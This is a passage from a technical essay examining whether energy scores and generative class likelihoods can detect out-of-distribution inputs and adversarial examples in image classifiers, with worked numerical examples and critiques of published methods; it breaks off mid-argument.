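We can also compute $-c(x)$ from an already trained classifier, without joint training. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated on six collections of outliers. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of normal images, the energy score caught 67 percent of outliers on average, compared with 49 percent for the top class probability. For a CIFAR-100 network, the figures were 26 and 20 percent.

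The AUROC gain on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, from 0.909 to 0.919, and the energy score had the lower AUROC on two of the six collections. Still, on SVHN the energy of the ordinary classifier, which had never learned a density, reached 0.91, well above the 0.67 of JEM's trained density. This is some evidence against the view that energy detects outliers because it approximates $-\log p(x)$.

Liu and colleagues maintain that the energy score is "theoretically aligned" with the density because cross-entropy training pushes down the energy of the training data. We can check this for a single step. If gradient descent with step size $\eta$ could move the logits directly, the offset for an image with correct class $y$ would change by

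$$\Delta c(x) \approx \eta \left( p_y - \sum_{k} p_k^2 \right)$$

For the logits (2, 0, −1) with the first class correct, the bracket is 0.84 − 0.73, or about 0.12, so the offset rises and the energy falls. If the third class is correct, the bracket is about −0.68 and the energy rises. Training therefore lowers the energy of images that the network already classifies well. By the end of training, these make up nearly all of the training set, so Liu and colleagues are right about the direction of the change. But the size of the change depends on how easy an image is to classify, and training has no counterpart to the JEM term that raises the energy of everything else. A rare but unmistakable image of a frog can therefore end up with a lower energy than a common but ambiguous one.

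A better explanation is that the energy score is a fuller measure of confidence. When the average logit is zero, $-c(x)$ equals the average of the $K$ log-probabilities, so it depends on every class, not just the most probable one. Suppose a ten-class network gives two images a top probability of 0.99. For the first, the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over nine classes, and the energy is about −6.1. For the second, almost all of the remainder goes to one class and the other eight share 0.00001, so the energy is about −11.3. The second image might get 0.99 for cat, almost all the rest for dog, and almost nothing for lorry. This pattern is typical of familiar images, but the top probability alone doesn't distinguish the two images.

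Liu and colleagues illustrate energy's advantage with two images, a CIFAR-10 image with a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, and a house number with a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. Part of that contrast is just scale, since a threshold between 0.99 and 1.0 would separate the two images equally well. Energy can outperform the top probability only where the two scores rank images differently.

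The energy is also close to minus the largest logit. The offset $c(x)$ lies between the largest logit and that logit plus $\log K$, which is about 2.3 for ten classes, and it almost equals the largest logit when the prediction is confident. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the energy and the largest logit as the scores commonly used when only the logits are available. Unfamiliar images probably activate the learned features less strongly, which shortens the feature vector and shrinks every logit. If so, the energy would be useful for detecting outliers even if it isn't a density.

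More recent work corrects the raw energy. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get systematically larger logits than others even when the evidence for an image is no stronger, so it subtracts each class's average logit on normal data before computing the energy. If the logits were log joint densities, these differences would be part of the density, and there would be no reason to remove them.

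Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on a large collection of outliers, with penalties that pushed the energy of normal images below one margin, $m_{\text{in}}$, and that of outliers above another, $m_{\text{out}}$. The share of outliers caught rose to 97 percent on CIFAR-10. In this case the energy does have an exact meaning. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible energy is

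$$E(x) = m_{\text{out}} - p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})$$

where $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that the image came from the normal training set and not from the outlier set. With margins of −23 and −5, an image that could equally well have come from either gets −14. The fine-tuned energy is a two-class classifier's output on a different scale, and it depends on which outliers the designer chose.

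### One detector per class

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) applies the energy reading directly to adversarial examples. Its method, known as GAT (generative adversarial training), uses a separate yes-or-no detector for each class. The cat detector, for example, trains on unaltered cat images as positives and images of everything else as negatives. PGD first alters the negatives so that the detector scores them as cat-like as possible. The training is called "asymmetrical" because only the negatives are altered.

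The altered negatives work much like the generated samples in JEM. Both procedures search for inputs that the current network scores too highly and then lower their scores. Yin and colleagues interpret the logit of detector $k$ as an unnormalised $\log p(x, k)$. The system assigns an input to the class whose detector gives the largest logit, and rejects the input as adversarial if that logit is below a threshold. In a second version, an ordinary classifier picks the class and the matching detector accepts or rejects the input.

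Unlike ordinary logits, these can't all be shifted by the same constant without effect. Adding 100 to all ten would make every detector confidently answer yes and greatly increase the loss on the negatives. But in an ideally trained cat detector, the logit is the log-odds that the input is a real cat and not an altered non-cat. It equals a log joint density only if the altered non-cats are spread evenly over the space of images, to the same extent for every class. Yin and colleagues note that the detectors don't define explicit densities, and the energy reading is an additional assumption.

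They tested the system with attacks on the classifier, on the detectors and on both together. They measured the mean distortion, which is the average Euclidean size of the change needed to defeat the system. It rose from the previous best of 3.68 to 5.65 on MNIST, and from 1.1 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A distortion of 5.65 is equivalent to shifting every MNIST pixel by 0.2, and 1.5 is equivalent to shifting every CIFAR-10 pixel value by about seven brightness steps out of 255. The defence failed under independent re-evaluation.

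### The energies of adversarial examples

If energy measured how unusual an input is, adversarial examples ought to have high energies. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that it depends on the attack. They start from the cross-entropy loss written as a difference of energies:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = E(x, y) - E(x)$$

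An attack such as ordinary PGD can increase this loss by raising the energy of the correct class, $E(x, y)$, or by lowering the energy of the input, $E(x)$. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, PGD did both. Its adversarial images had much lower $E(x)$ than clean images, so a detector that flags high energies would rate them as more normal than the clean ones. Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class tended to raise $E(x)$ instead, and the energies of Carlini-Wagner examples overlapped completely with those of clean images.

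Jiang and colleagues describe adversarial examples as high-energy points, which seems to contradict this, but they plot $E(x, y)$, the energy of a single class. If that class is the correct one, its energy is minus the correct logit. An attack tends to lower that logit, which raises the energy. A detector can't use this energy because computing it requires knowing the correct class.

Adversarial training brings the energies of clean and altered images closer together. Mirza and colleagues compared eight adversarially trained networks, with accuracies under attack from 49 to 71 percent, and found that the change in $E(x)$ shrank towards zero as robustness increased. Jiang and colleagues measured an average gap of 10.18 for a standard network, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 after adversarial training. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025)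 found that the gap in $E(x)$ widens abruptly when adversarial training starts to overfit, and that penalizing the gap helps prevent overfitting.

These networks also generate images surprisingly well. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) had already linked adversarial training to energy-based models. By adjusting images to lower their energy, the 2024 study reached a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) of 31, better than JEM's 38, with a network not trained to generate images. However, the results depended heavily on the starting point. With another network, the distance was 97 when the search began from a rough average of the class's training images and 357 when it began from random noise. The energy seems to be much more informative near real images than far from them.

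Even so, adversarial training doesn't determine the offset, because its loss is still cross-entropy, computed on altered images. The regularities in $E(x)$ must come from the way real networks tie the offset to the class probabilities. This fits the view of energy as a measure of confidence, since PGD keeps raising the loss and so tends to produce very confident mistakes. A small gap in $E(x)$ between clean and adversarial images doesn't prove that a network is robust, because the Carlini-Wagner examples fooled a standard network while leaving $E(x)$ almost unchanged.

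## The argument that generative class scores have a clear meaning

Li and colleagues build their classifier as a probability model of the images, rather than starting with a classifier's logits and looking for a density that fits them, as in the energy-based reading. They use the model's class scores both to choose the label and to help decide whether to trust it. Every part of the model already integrates to 1, so it avoids the constant $Z$ that made JEM so hard to train.

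### The premises

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat, and a classifier labels it "dog". Li and colleagues use this case to illustrate an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The logit of a generative classifier for class $y$ is $\log p(x, y)$, the log of the joint density of the input and the class.
2. The model's density closely approximates the distribution that the data come from.
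3. When a classifier mislabels an unambiguous input, the score for the predicted class is far below the scores of normal members of that class.
4. Therefore, a threshold on the score for the predicted class exposes the input.

To see why the third premise is plausible, suppose that a normal cat photograph scores −100 for "cat" and −160 for "dog", and that normal dog photographs score about −100 for "dog". An adversary might change the cat photograph so that a separate, discriminative network classifies it as "dog", while hardly affecting these scores. Its "dog" score is then still about 60 below that of a normal dog photograph, so the detector flags it.

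To make the generative classifier output "dog" for a picture of a cat, an adversary has to change the image until its "dog" score exceeds its "cat" score. If the scores cross near −130, both are abnormally low and the threshold still catches the image. If they cross near −100, the image scores as well for "dog" as a real dog does. Such an image really is ambiguous if the density is accurate, so it doesn't count against the argument. But if the density is inaccurate, the image may still plainly show a cat, and the detector misses it. The model therefore has to be accurate on any image an adversary can produce, not just on ordinary photographs.

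In their conference slides, Li and colleagues ask whether generative classifiers are more robust and answer "Yes (when you have a good generative model)". This condition is hard to meet because some generative models assign higher likelihoods to outliers than to normal data, as *Likelihood Regret* (2020) notes.

Li's short first version of the argument, from 2018, was more geometric. It used a generative model to reconstruct an image from the image itself and its predicted label, then measured the distance between the reconstruction and the input. If an altered image of a cat was labelled "dog", the reconstruction would look like a dog and so be far from the input. This version assumed that the images of each class lie on a manifold (a thin, curved surface in the space of all images), that the manifolds of different classes don't intersect, and that the model approximates them well.

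Li and colleagues later replaced the distance with a log-density, which they wrote as $\log p(x \mid y)$ in 2018 and as $\log p(x, y)$ in 2019. When the classes are equally common, the two differ only by a constant, so shifting the threshold by that constant gives the same detector.

### An example with two bell curves

Suppose that inputs are single numbers and that two equally common classes follow bell curves with a variance of 1, one centred at +1 and the other at −1. The log-odds in favour of the +1 class are

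$$\log p(x \mid {+1}) - \log p(x \mid {-1}) = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

The log-density under the +1 class is $-0.92 - (x-1)^2/2$.

| Input $x$ | Log-odds for +1 | Probability of +1 | Log-density under +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.92 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | −2.92 |
| 10 | 20 | almost 1 | −41.4 |

The classifier is only moderately confident at $x = 1$, the centre of the class, but almost certain at $x = 10$, where the density under the predicted class is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times lower. The log-odds are most extreme for inputs that resemble neither class.

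Both numbers are correct, as they were for the 30-kilogram pumpkin that had to be classified as either a lemon or a grapefruit. If a discriminative classifier's two logits average zero here, they are $x$ and $-x$, so its largest logit is 1 at $x = 1$ and 10 at $x = 10$. A detector that flagged small maximum logits would therefore treat $x = 10$ as safer than $x = 1$, even though $x = 10$ is the stranger input.

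A detector can use the density to identify inputs that are unusual for a class. About 5 percent of inputs from the +1 class lie more than 1.96 from its centre, where the log-density is below −2.84. A detector with that threshold would flag inputs of 3 and 10 but not 1.

The exemption for ambiguous inputs matters here too. Moving an input from 1 to just below 0 flips the predicted class, and its log-density under the new class is about −1.42. Any density threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject many normal inputs. But inputs near 0 come from either class about equally often, so the new label isn't clearly wrong.

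### Three detection rules

Li and colleagues propose three rules. Write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class and $\delta$ for a threshold computed from training data.

- **Marginal detection** rejects an input if $-\log p(x) > \delta$, that is, if the input is improbable whatever its class.
- **Logit detection** rejects an input if $-\log p(x, \hat{y}) > \delta$, that is, if the input and its predicted class are improbable together. This rule implements the cat-and-dog argument. The threshold can differ between classes.
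- **Divergence detection** rejects an input if $D(\bar{p}_{\hat{y}} \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)) > \delta$. Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the list of class probabilities for the input, $\bar{p}_{\hat{y}}$ is the average of such lists over training examples of the predicted class, and $D$ measures how different two lists are.

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_k a_k \log (a_k / b_k)$, which is zero when the lists are identical. Suppose the average list for cats is $a$ = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). An image with probabilities $b$ = (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) has a divergence of about 0.44, and one with $b$ = (0.999998, 0.000001, 0.000001) has a divergence of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.1 would reject the first image as underconfident and the second as overconfident.

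Divergence detection uses class probabilities, which any classifier with a softmax supplies, so it does not need a generative model. Li and colleagues also apply it to discriminative networks for which they mark the other two rules as not applicable. Its successes are therefore not evidence that generative class scores have a special meaning.

They see an advantage in the first two rules using the same model for classification and detection. If an adversary has to change an image more to fool the classifier, the image also moves further from what is normal under the model, which makes it easier to detect. Sharing also avoids training a second model. The 2018 reconstruction method needed one because it defended an ordinary convolutional network.

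But sharing the model makes marginal and logit detection nearly the same test. The two statistics are related by

$$-\log p(x, \hat{y}) = -\log p(x) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

When the generative classifier makes the prediction, $\hat{y}$ is its most probable class, so $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$ is at least $1/K$. The last term is then at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 0.7 for two, while image scores can easily vary by tens or hundreds. On the two-class task that Li and colleagues used, the two rules' detection rates mostly differed by no more than a few percentage points. Separate thresholds can create a larger difference if some classes have much higher typical scores than others.

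Logit detection is more clearly useful when a separate network makes the prediction. In the cat example, an altered image could keep its "cat" score of −100, and therefore a normal marginal likelihood, while the separate network classifies it as a dog. Marginal detection would accept the image, but logit detection would reject it because its "dog" score of −160 is too low.

### How the deep Bayes classifier estimates its scores

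We can calculate the densities of the two bell curves exactly. Images need a much more flexible model, so Li and colleagues use deep generative models and call the result a deep Bayes classifier. This classifier only estimates $\log p(x, y)$.

The model describes how an image could arise. In the simplest version, the first step is to draw a class $y$ and a latent vector $z$, a list of unobserved numbers that can represent such things as the slant and thickness of a digit. The later MNIST models use 64 of these numbers. A neural network called the decoder turns $z$ and $y$ into an average image, and independent random noise on each pixel completes the picture. This is less restrictive than naive Bayes, because the pixels are independent only once both the class and the latent vector are known. The score has to account for every latent vector that might have produced the image:

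$$p(x, y) = \int p(x \mid z, y)\, p(z, y)\, dz$$

Nobody can compute this 64-dimensional integral exactly. Averaging over random latent vectors wouldn't work well either, because almost none of them would produce anything like the image. A second network, the encoder, therefore takes the image and the class as input and outputs a distribution $q(z \mid x, y)$ from which we can sample plausible latent vectors. The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder (VAE).

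Proposals from the encoder are not a fair sample, so each one needs a weight to correct for how likely the encoder was to propose it. The estimated score is the log of the average weight over $S$ samples:

$$\log p(x, y) \approx \log \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} w_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{p(x, z_s, y)}{q(z_s \mid x, y)}$$

This method is called importance sampling. Li and colleagues use 10 samples per class, so classifying one digit takes 100 passes through the decoder. Their 2018 formula sums the weights instead of averaging them. This adds $\log 10$ to every score, which is harmless as long as the threshold includes it too.

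The average weight is correct in expectation, but its logarithm is too low on average, because a logarithm falls more when the weight is too low than it rises when the weight is too high by the same amount. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, prove that the expected estimate is a lower bound on the true log-density, never gets worse with more samples, and approaches the true value as the number of samples grows if the weights are bounded. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the same ordering of the bounds. *Hierarchical Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2019) states that the bound generally stays strictly below the true value with any finite number of samples.

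With a single sample, the expected estimate is the variational bound, which ordinary VAE training maximises. The bound is lower than the true log-density by the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true distribution of latent vectors given the image. So a score can be low because the image is improbable or because the encoder's distribution is a poor match for the true one.

Burda and colleagues suggest that an encoder may be good enough even if only 20 percent of its proposals land in the right region. Suppose those proposals have a weight of $46e^{-100}$ and the rest have a weight of $e^{-100}$. The average weight is $10e^{-100}$, so the true score is about −97.7. The expected estimate is −99.2 with one sample and −97.9 with ten. The expected estimate can't exceed the true score, but the estimate from a single run can. With ten samples, about one run in three gives an estimate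 above the true score, and about one in nine has no good proposal and gives −100.

Now suppose that only one proposal in a thousand has a high weight, but that weight is enough higher than before to keep the true score at −97.7. An estimate from ten samples will then be −100 about 99 percent of the time. If the other proposals had much smaller weights, the error could be far larger. *A Tutorial on VAEs* (2020) warns that the estimate may require a prohibitive number of samples when the encoder is far from the true distribution.

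This probably matters most for the inputs a detector is meant to catch. The encoder trains on normal images paired with their correct labels. When the classifier tests an altered cat for the class "dog", the encoder must propose latent vectors for a combination that was not in its training data. Its proposals are likely to be worse, which would lower the estimated score. That may help detection, but the low score would then partly measure the encoder's failure and not the density. The 2018 version found no significant gain in clean accuracy beyond 10 samples, but this doesn't show that 10 samples are enough to estimate the scores well, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest.

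*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses the same construction. It applies a softmax to approximate values of $\log p(x, y)$, with one latent variable for adversarial changes and another for everything else.

### The squared-error likelihood

Even a perfect estimate of the integral would depend on how the decoder scores a mismatch between its average image and the real one. Li and colleagues use squared error. As *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) notes, squared error is equivalent to assuming Gaussian noise with a constant variance. For an image with $D$ pixel values and a decoder output $\mu$, the negative log-likelihood is

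$$-\log p(x \mid z, y) = \frac{\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{D}{2} \log (2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ has a large effect on the class scores. Suppose that for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the decoder's best 4 has a squared error of 10 and its best 9 has a squared error of 20. With $\sigma = 1$, the log-likelihoods are about −725 for the 4 and −730 for the 9. With $\sigma = 0.1$, they are about 585 and 85. If these terms dominate the scores, the odds in favour of 4 are about 150 to 1 with $\sigma = 1$ and $e^{500}$ to 1 with $\sigma = 0.1$.

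So the choice of $\sigma$ can distort the log-odds as well as the densities. Discriminative classifiers have the advantage in this respect, because their training fits the log-odds directly, while generative training fits the images and produces class probabilities as a by-product. A poor value of $\sigma$ can also change which images look abnormal, because $\sigma$ determines how much a pixel mismatch counts relative to an unusual latent vector. Learning the variance from the data can reduce the problem, and *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* reports much better performance from doing so.

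### What survives of the clear meaning

A generative class score has a probabilistic meaning that an individual discriminative logit lacks. The model's density must integrate to 1, so raising it for some images lowers it for others. Training therefore constrains any offset shared by all of an image's class scores, whereas cross-entropy is unchanged when the same amount is added to every logit.

It is much less clear that the data determine the score's value. They would for an ideal model with unlimited data and an exact integral, but in practice two competent designers who choose different noise levels or encoders can get very different scores for the same image. The deep Bayes classifier's logit is best described as a noisy estimate of the log joint density under one particular model of images, and this estimate is too low on average. Whether the logit is useful for detecting adversarial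 examples depends on how well that model fits.

Li and colleagues concluded that squared error on pixels is poorly suited to natural photographs, so for the full CIFAR-10 task they modelled features from VGG16, a network trained as a discriminative classifier. The score then estimates $\log p(\phi(x), y)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features, so the density is over features rather than images. Two images with the same features get the same score, however strange one of them may be. The meaning of this generative score therefore depends on the features the discriminative network learned.

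## Whether a high likelihood means closeness to the class

Li and colleagues' detector accepts an input if its generative class score is high enough. Even if the score were the true value of $\log p(x, y)$, as they intend, the detector would still assume that an input with a high density under the class is a normal member of the class. That assumption is harmless for the weights of lemons and grapefruit, but it often fails for images, partly because of what a density is and partly because of what generative models learn.

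### Density depends on the coordinates

A density is an amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when the units do. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes each input $x$ as $f(x)$, the new density is

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\left|\det J_f(x)\right|}$$

The denominator is the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume and so lowers the density.

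*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives an example in which re-encoding the data removes all differences in density. Each value of a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) is replaced with its cumulative probability, the share of the distribution below it. The value 0 becomes 0.5 and the value 3 becomes 0.9987. Originally, 0 was 90 times as dense as 3, but the new variable is uniform between 0 and 1, so every point has a density of 1. No density threshold can now separate common values from rare ones, even though the original values can be fully recovered. The paper also proves that a suitable re-encoding can produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density, including the reverse of the original one.

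Their example uses coloured pixels, each made of three brightness values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube with sides of 10 brightness units. About one in 1,000 is white, from a cube with sides of 1 unit. The white pixels stand out to any viewer, but they have the same density as the black ones because there are a thousandth as many of them in a thousandth of the volume.

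Ordinary image formats re-encode brightness too, often storing something close to the square root of the light intensity. Compare a uniformly dark image, with an intensity of 0.04 everywhere, to a uniformly bright one at 0.81. Taking square roots raises the density of the bright image relative to the dark one by a factor of 4.5 per pixel value. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that adds up to about 4,600 nats. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm and equals about 1.44 bits.)

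The classifier's decisions don't suffer from this, because the same determinant divides the density under every class and cancels from their ratio:

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(f(x) \mid a)}{p_{\text{new}}(f(x) \mid b)} = \log \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x \mid b)}$$

Re-encoding therefore leaves the log-odds unchanged and lowers the common offset by $\log |\det J_f(x)|$. Once the coordinates are chosen, the data determine a generative classifier's offset. But the detector applies its threshold to this offset, which is the part of the score that depends on the choice of coordinates.

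One could reply that a detector always works in fixed coordinates. Digital images also come from a finite set, and each has a probability that no invertible relabelling can change. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't directly apply to discrete data, but point out that the choice of categories then has a similar influence.

The better reply is to threshold the ratio $p(x \mid y) / p_{\text{bg}}(x)$, where the background density $p_{\text{bg}}$ describes abnormal inputs. The Jacobian cancels here as well, but the designer has to guess how abnormal inputs are distributed. Thresholding the density alone implicitly relies on such a guess too, because it is equivalent to using a uniform background. A uniform background describes adversarial examples poorly, because uniformly random pixels look like television static, whereas adversarial examples lie very close to normal photographs.

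### The densest point can be atypical

Even in agreed coordinates, the region of highest density may contain almost no data. Suppose that inputs with $d = 3{,}072$ values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2}$$

The squared length $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072 for nearly every sample. Samples therefore lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre. The centre has a log-density 1,536 nats above that of a typical sample, while the samples' log-densities have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. A detector that flags low densities would treat the centre as the most normal input, although samples practically never fall near it.

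In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the Gaussian never resemble it. If the images of a class followed such a distribution, their featureless average would have a higher likelihood than any real member of the class.

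Nalisnick and colleagues respond with a two-sided test. It flags an input if its log-density is far from the average in either direction:

$$\left| -\log p(x) - H \right| > \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the average value of $-\log p(x)$, which they estimate from the training data. For the Gaussian, the left side equals $\frac{1}{2}\left|d - \lVert x \rVert^2\right|$, which is 1,536 at the centre and close to zero in the shell. Li and colleagues' marginal and logit rules set only a lower limit, but a designer could easily add an upper one.

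The appendix of *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* describes a variant of the test, because the log-likelihoods of ImageNet training images were highly asymmetrical. The variant sets the two limits to cut off equal shares of the training images instead of placing them at equal distances from the mean. It performed about as well as the original test.

A two-sided test still checks only one number. In the Gaussian example, the input (55.4, 0, 0, …, 0) has the same density as a typical sample, so it passes, although its first value is 55 standard deviations from the mean. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the idea of a typical set is hard to extend beyond simple distributions. The test's result also depends on the coordinates. After the cumulative-probability mapping, every log-density equals the average,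 so the test accepts every input.

### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods

Real generative models also fail at this. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow, on CIFAR-10. A flow is an invertible network whose density can be computed exactly. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean more likely images. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.389. The model therefore rated the SVHN images more likely by about 3,300 bits per image on average, although they are unlike its training images.

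The same reversal occurred with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothes assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. A model trained on SVHN, however, did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihoods under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

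Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have similar means, but SVHN's vary less. A second-order approximation of the log-density around the mean then predicts a higher average likelihood for SVHN, at least for a simplified version of Glow. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, did raise their likelihood.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, dispute this. They added noise to SVHN that raised its pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which implies changes of less than two brightness steps in a typical pixel. The variance was still much lower than CIFAR-10's 0.0626, but SVHN's likelihoods fell below CIFAR-10's, so variance alone can't explain the reversal. The result also suggests that an adversarial change could lower the likelihood just by adding fine-grained noise, whether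 or not the image still resembles its predicted class.

Another explanation is that likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 across a dozen collections. In a controlled test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler.

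Lu and colleagues found a similar bias in several kinds of model. When they trained Glow on a single complicated image, it ranked the CIFAR-10 test images in nearly the same order as a Glow model trained on the full collection, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two stages of training. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.13. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, share the bias. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that these models assigned their highest likelihoods to blurry and cartoon-like images, though the training data contained no cartoons.

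These findings suggest subtracting the complexity. Serrà and colleagues score an image as

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is its compressed size in bits. A compressor implicitly defines a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$ for each image, so $S$ is a log-ratio of the kind that Le Lan and Dinh recommend, with the compressor as the background model. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The gains were smaller for unfamiliar images that resemble the training set. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, and only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++.

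*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) instead attributes misleadingly high likelihoods to the background of the image, such as the number of black pixels around a digit. It divides the likelihood by that of a second model, trained on randomly altered inputs to capture only the background, and reports large gains in detection on images and genomic sequences.

Lu and colleagues doubt that such corrections remove the underlying bias. In their test, Glow scores with a JPEG-based correction still had a rank correlation of 0.96 with image simplicity. But subtracting compressed size ought to weaken that correlation, so the result needs an independent check.

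The two-sided typicality test had mixed results on the same problem. Nalisnick and colleagues applied it in 2019 to the average log-likelihood of a batch of images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, the test flagged 42 percent of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones. With PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothes, it flagged only 1 percent of batches of letters, even with 25 images per batch, because the clothes and letters had almost identical likelihoods. Testing batches is also of limited use against an adversary who submits one altered image among many normal ones.

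The problem remains open. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats this "likelihood paradox" as a reason to look for other statistics, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work showing that it can arise even with a perfect density model.

In defence of Li and colleagues, they were trying to detect adversarial examples rather than house numbers. An adversarial example is an altered copy of a normal image, with much the same background and complexity, so these influences change little between the original and the copy. Comparing the two might well show a drop in the score. But the detector has only the altered image, so it must distinguish that drop from the variation in scores between images.

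### The label is a tiny part of the likelihood

That variation contributes far more to $-\log_2 p(x)$ than the label does. This quantity is the number of bits an ideal compressor based on the model would need to store the image. At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 9,200 bits, while identifying one of ten equally common classes takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, draw two conclusions from this comparison, the first about training. A generative classifier minimises the average of $-\log p(x, y)$, the sum of $-\log p(x)$ and $-\log p(y \mid x)$. If the model gives all ten labels equal probability, the second term is only 3.3 bits. Shortening the description of the pixels by 0.04 percent therefore improves the loss as much as going from random guessing to perfect classification.

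In their experiments, a class-conditional PixelCNN++ trained only for likelihood reached 3.05 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 but classified 25 percent of the images correctly. When they gave the classification term a weight of 1,000, accuracy rose to 86 percent and the likelihood worsened to 3.34 bits per dimension. With a version of Glow, accuracy rose from 57 to 83 percent and the likelihood worsened from 3.47 to 3.54. Extra weight on classification makes the log-odds more useful, but the class scores are then no longer the best available estimates of the log joint density.

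The second conclusion is that likelihood may be a poor way to detect a wrong label. A ten-class model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99999 when that class leads each of the others by only about 14 nats, or 20 bits. A photograph of a cat may therefore score just 20 bits lower with the label "dog" than with the correct label. Normal images differ from one another by far more than that. Fetaya and colleagues set their detection threshold at 4.0 bits per dimension, and 21 percent of clean CIFAR-10 test images fell on the wrong side of it, although the average was about 3.5. More than one normal image in five was therefore at least 1,400 bits less likely than average. When Fetaya and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of test images under the correct label and under the most probable wrong one, the wrong labels did not stand out as outliers.

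The bit count limits how much a correct label can save on average, but the penalty for a wrong label has no upper limit, so the gap between right and wrong labels could still be large. A clear picture of a cat might be thousands of bits less likely under the true distribution of dog photographs than under that of cat photographs. But likelihood training does little to make a model learn such a gap once the image is clearly more likely under the correct class than under the others. Li and colleagues' argument works only if the model learns the gap anyway.

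Dividing by the model's own marginal likelihood to remove the variation between images leaves the probability of the predicted class, since $\log p(x, \hat{y}) - \log p(x) = \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$. A discriminative classifier already provides this probability. A likelihood ratio can add information about the input only if it divides by the likelihood under a separate background model.

### Near-optimal models that miss adversarial examples

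Li and colleagues respond to all these failures by saying that the generative model has to be good. But Fetaya and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect model, in the sense of one close to the data distribution on average, isn't guaranteed to detect adversarial examples.

They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the true joint distribution $p(x, y)$ and the model $q(x, y)$. They choose three tolerances, each as small as they like: $\epsilon$ for the divergence, $\delta$ for the classifier's doubt, and $\Delta$ for the size of an adversarial change. Given enough dimensions, there are then a distribution $p$ and a model $q$ with these properties:

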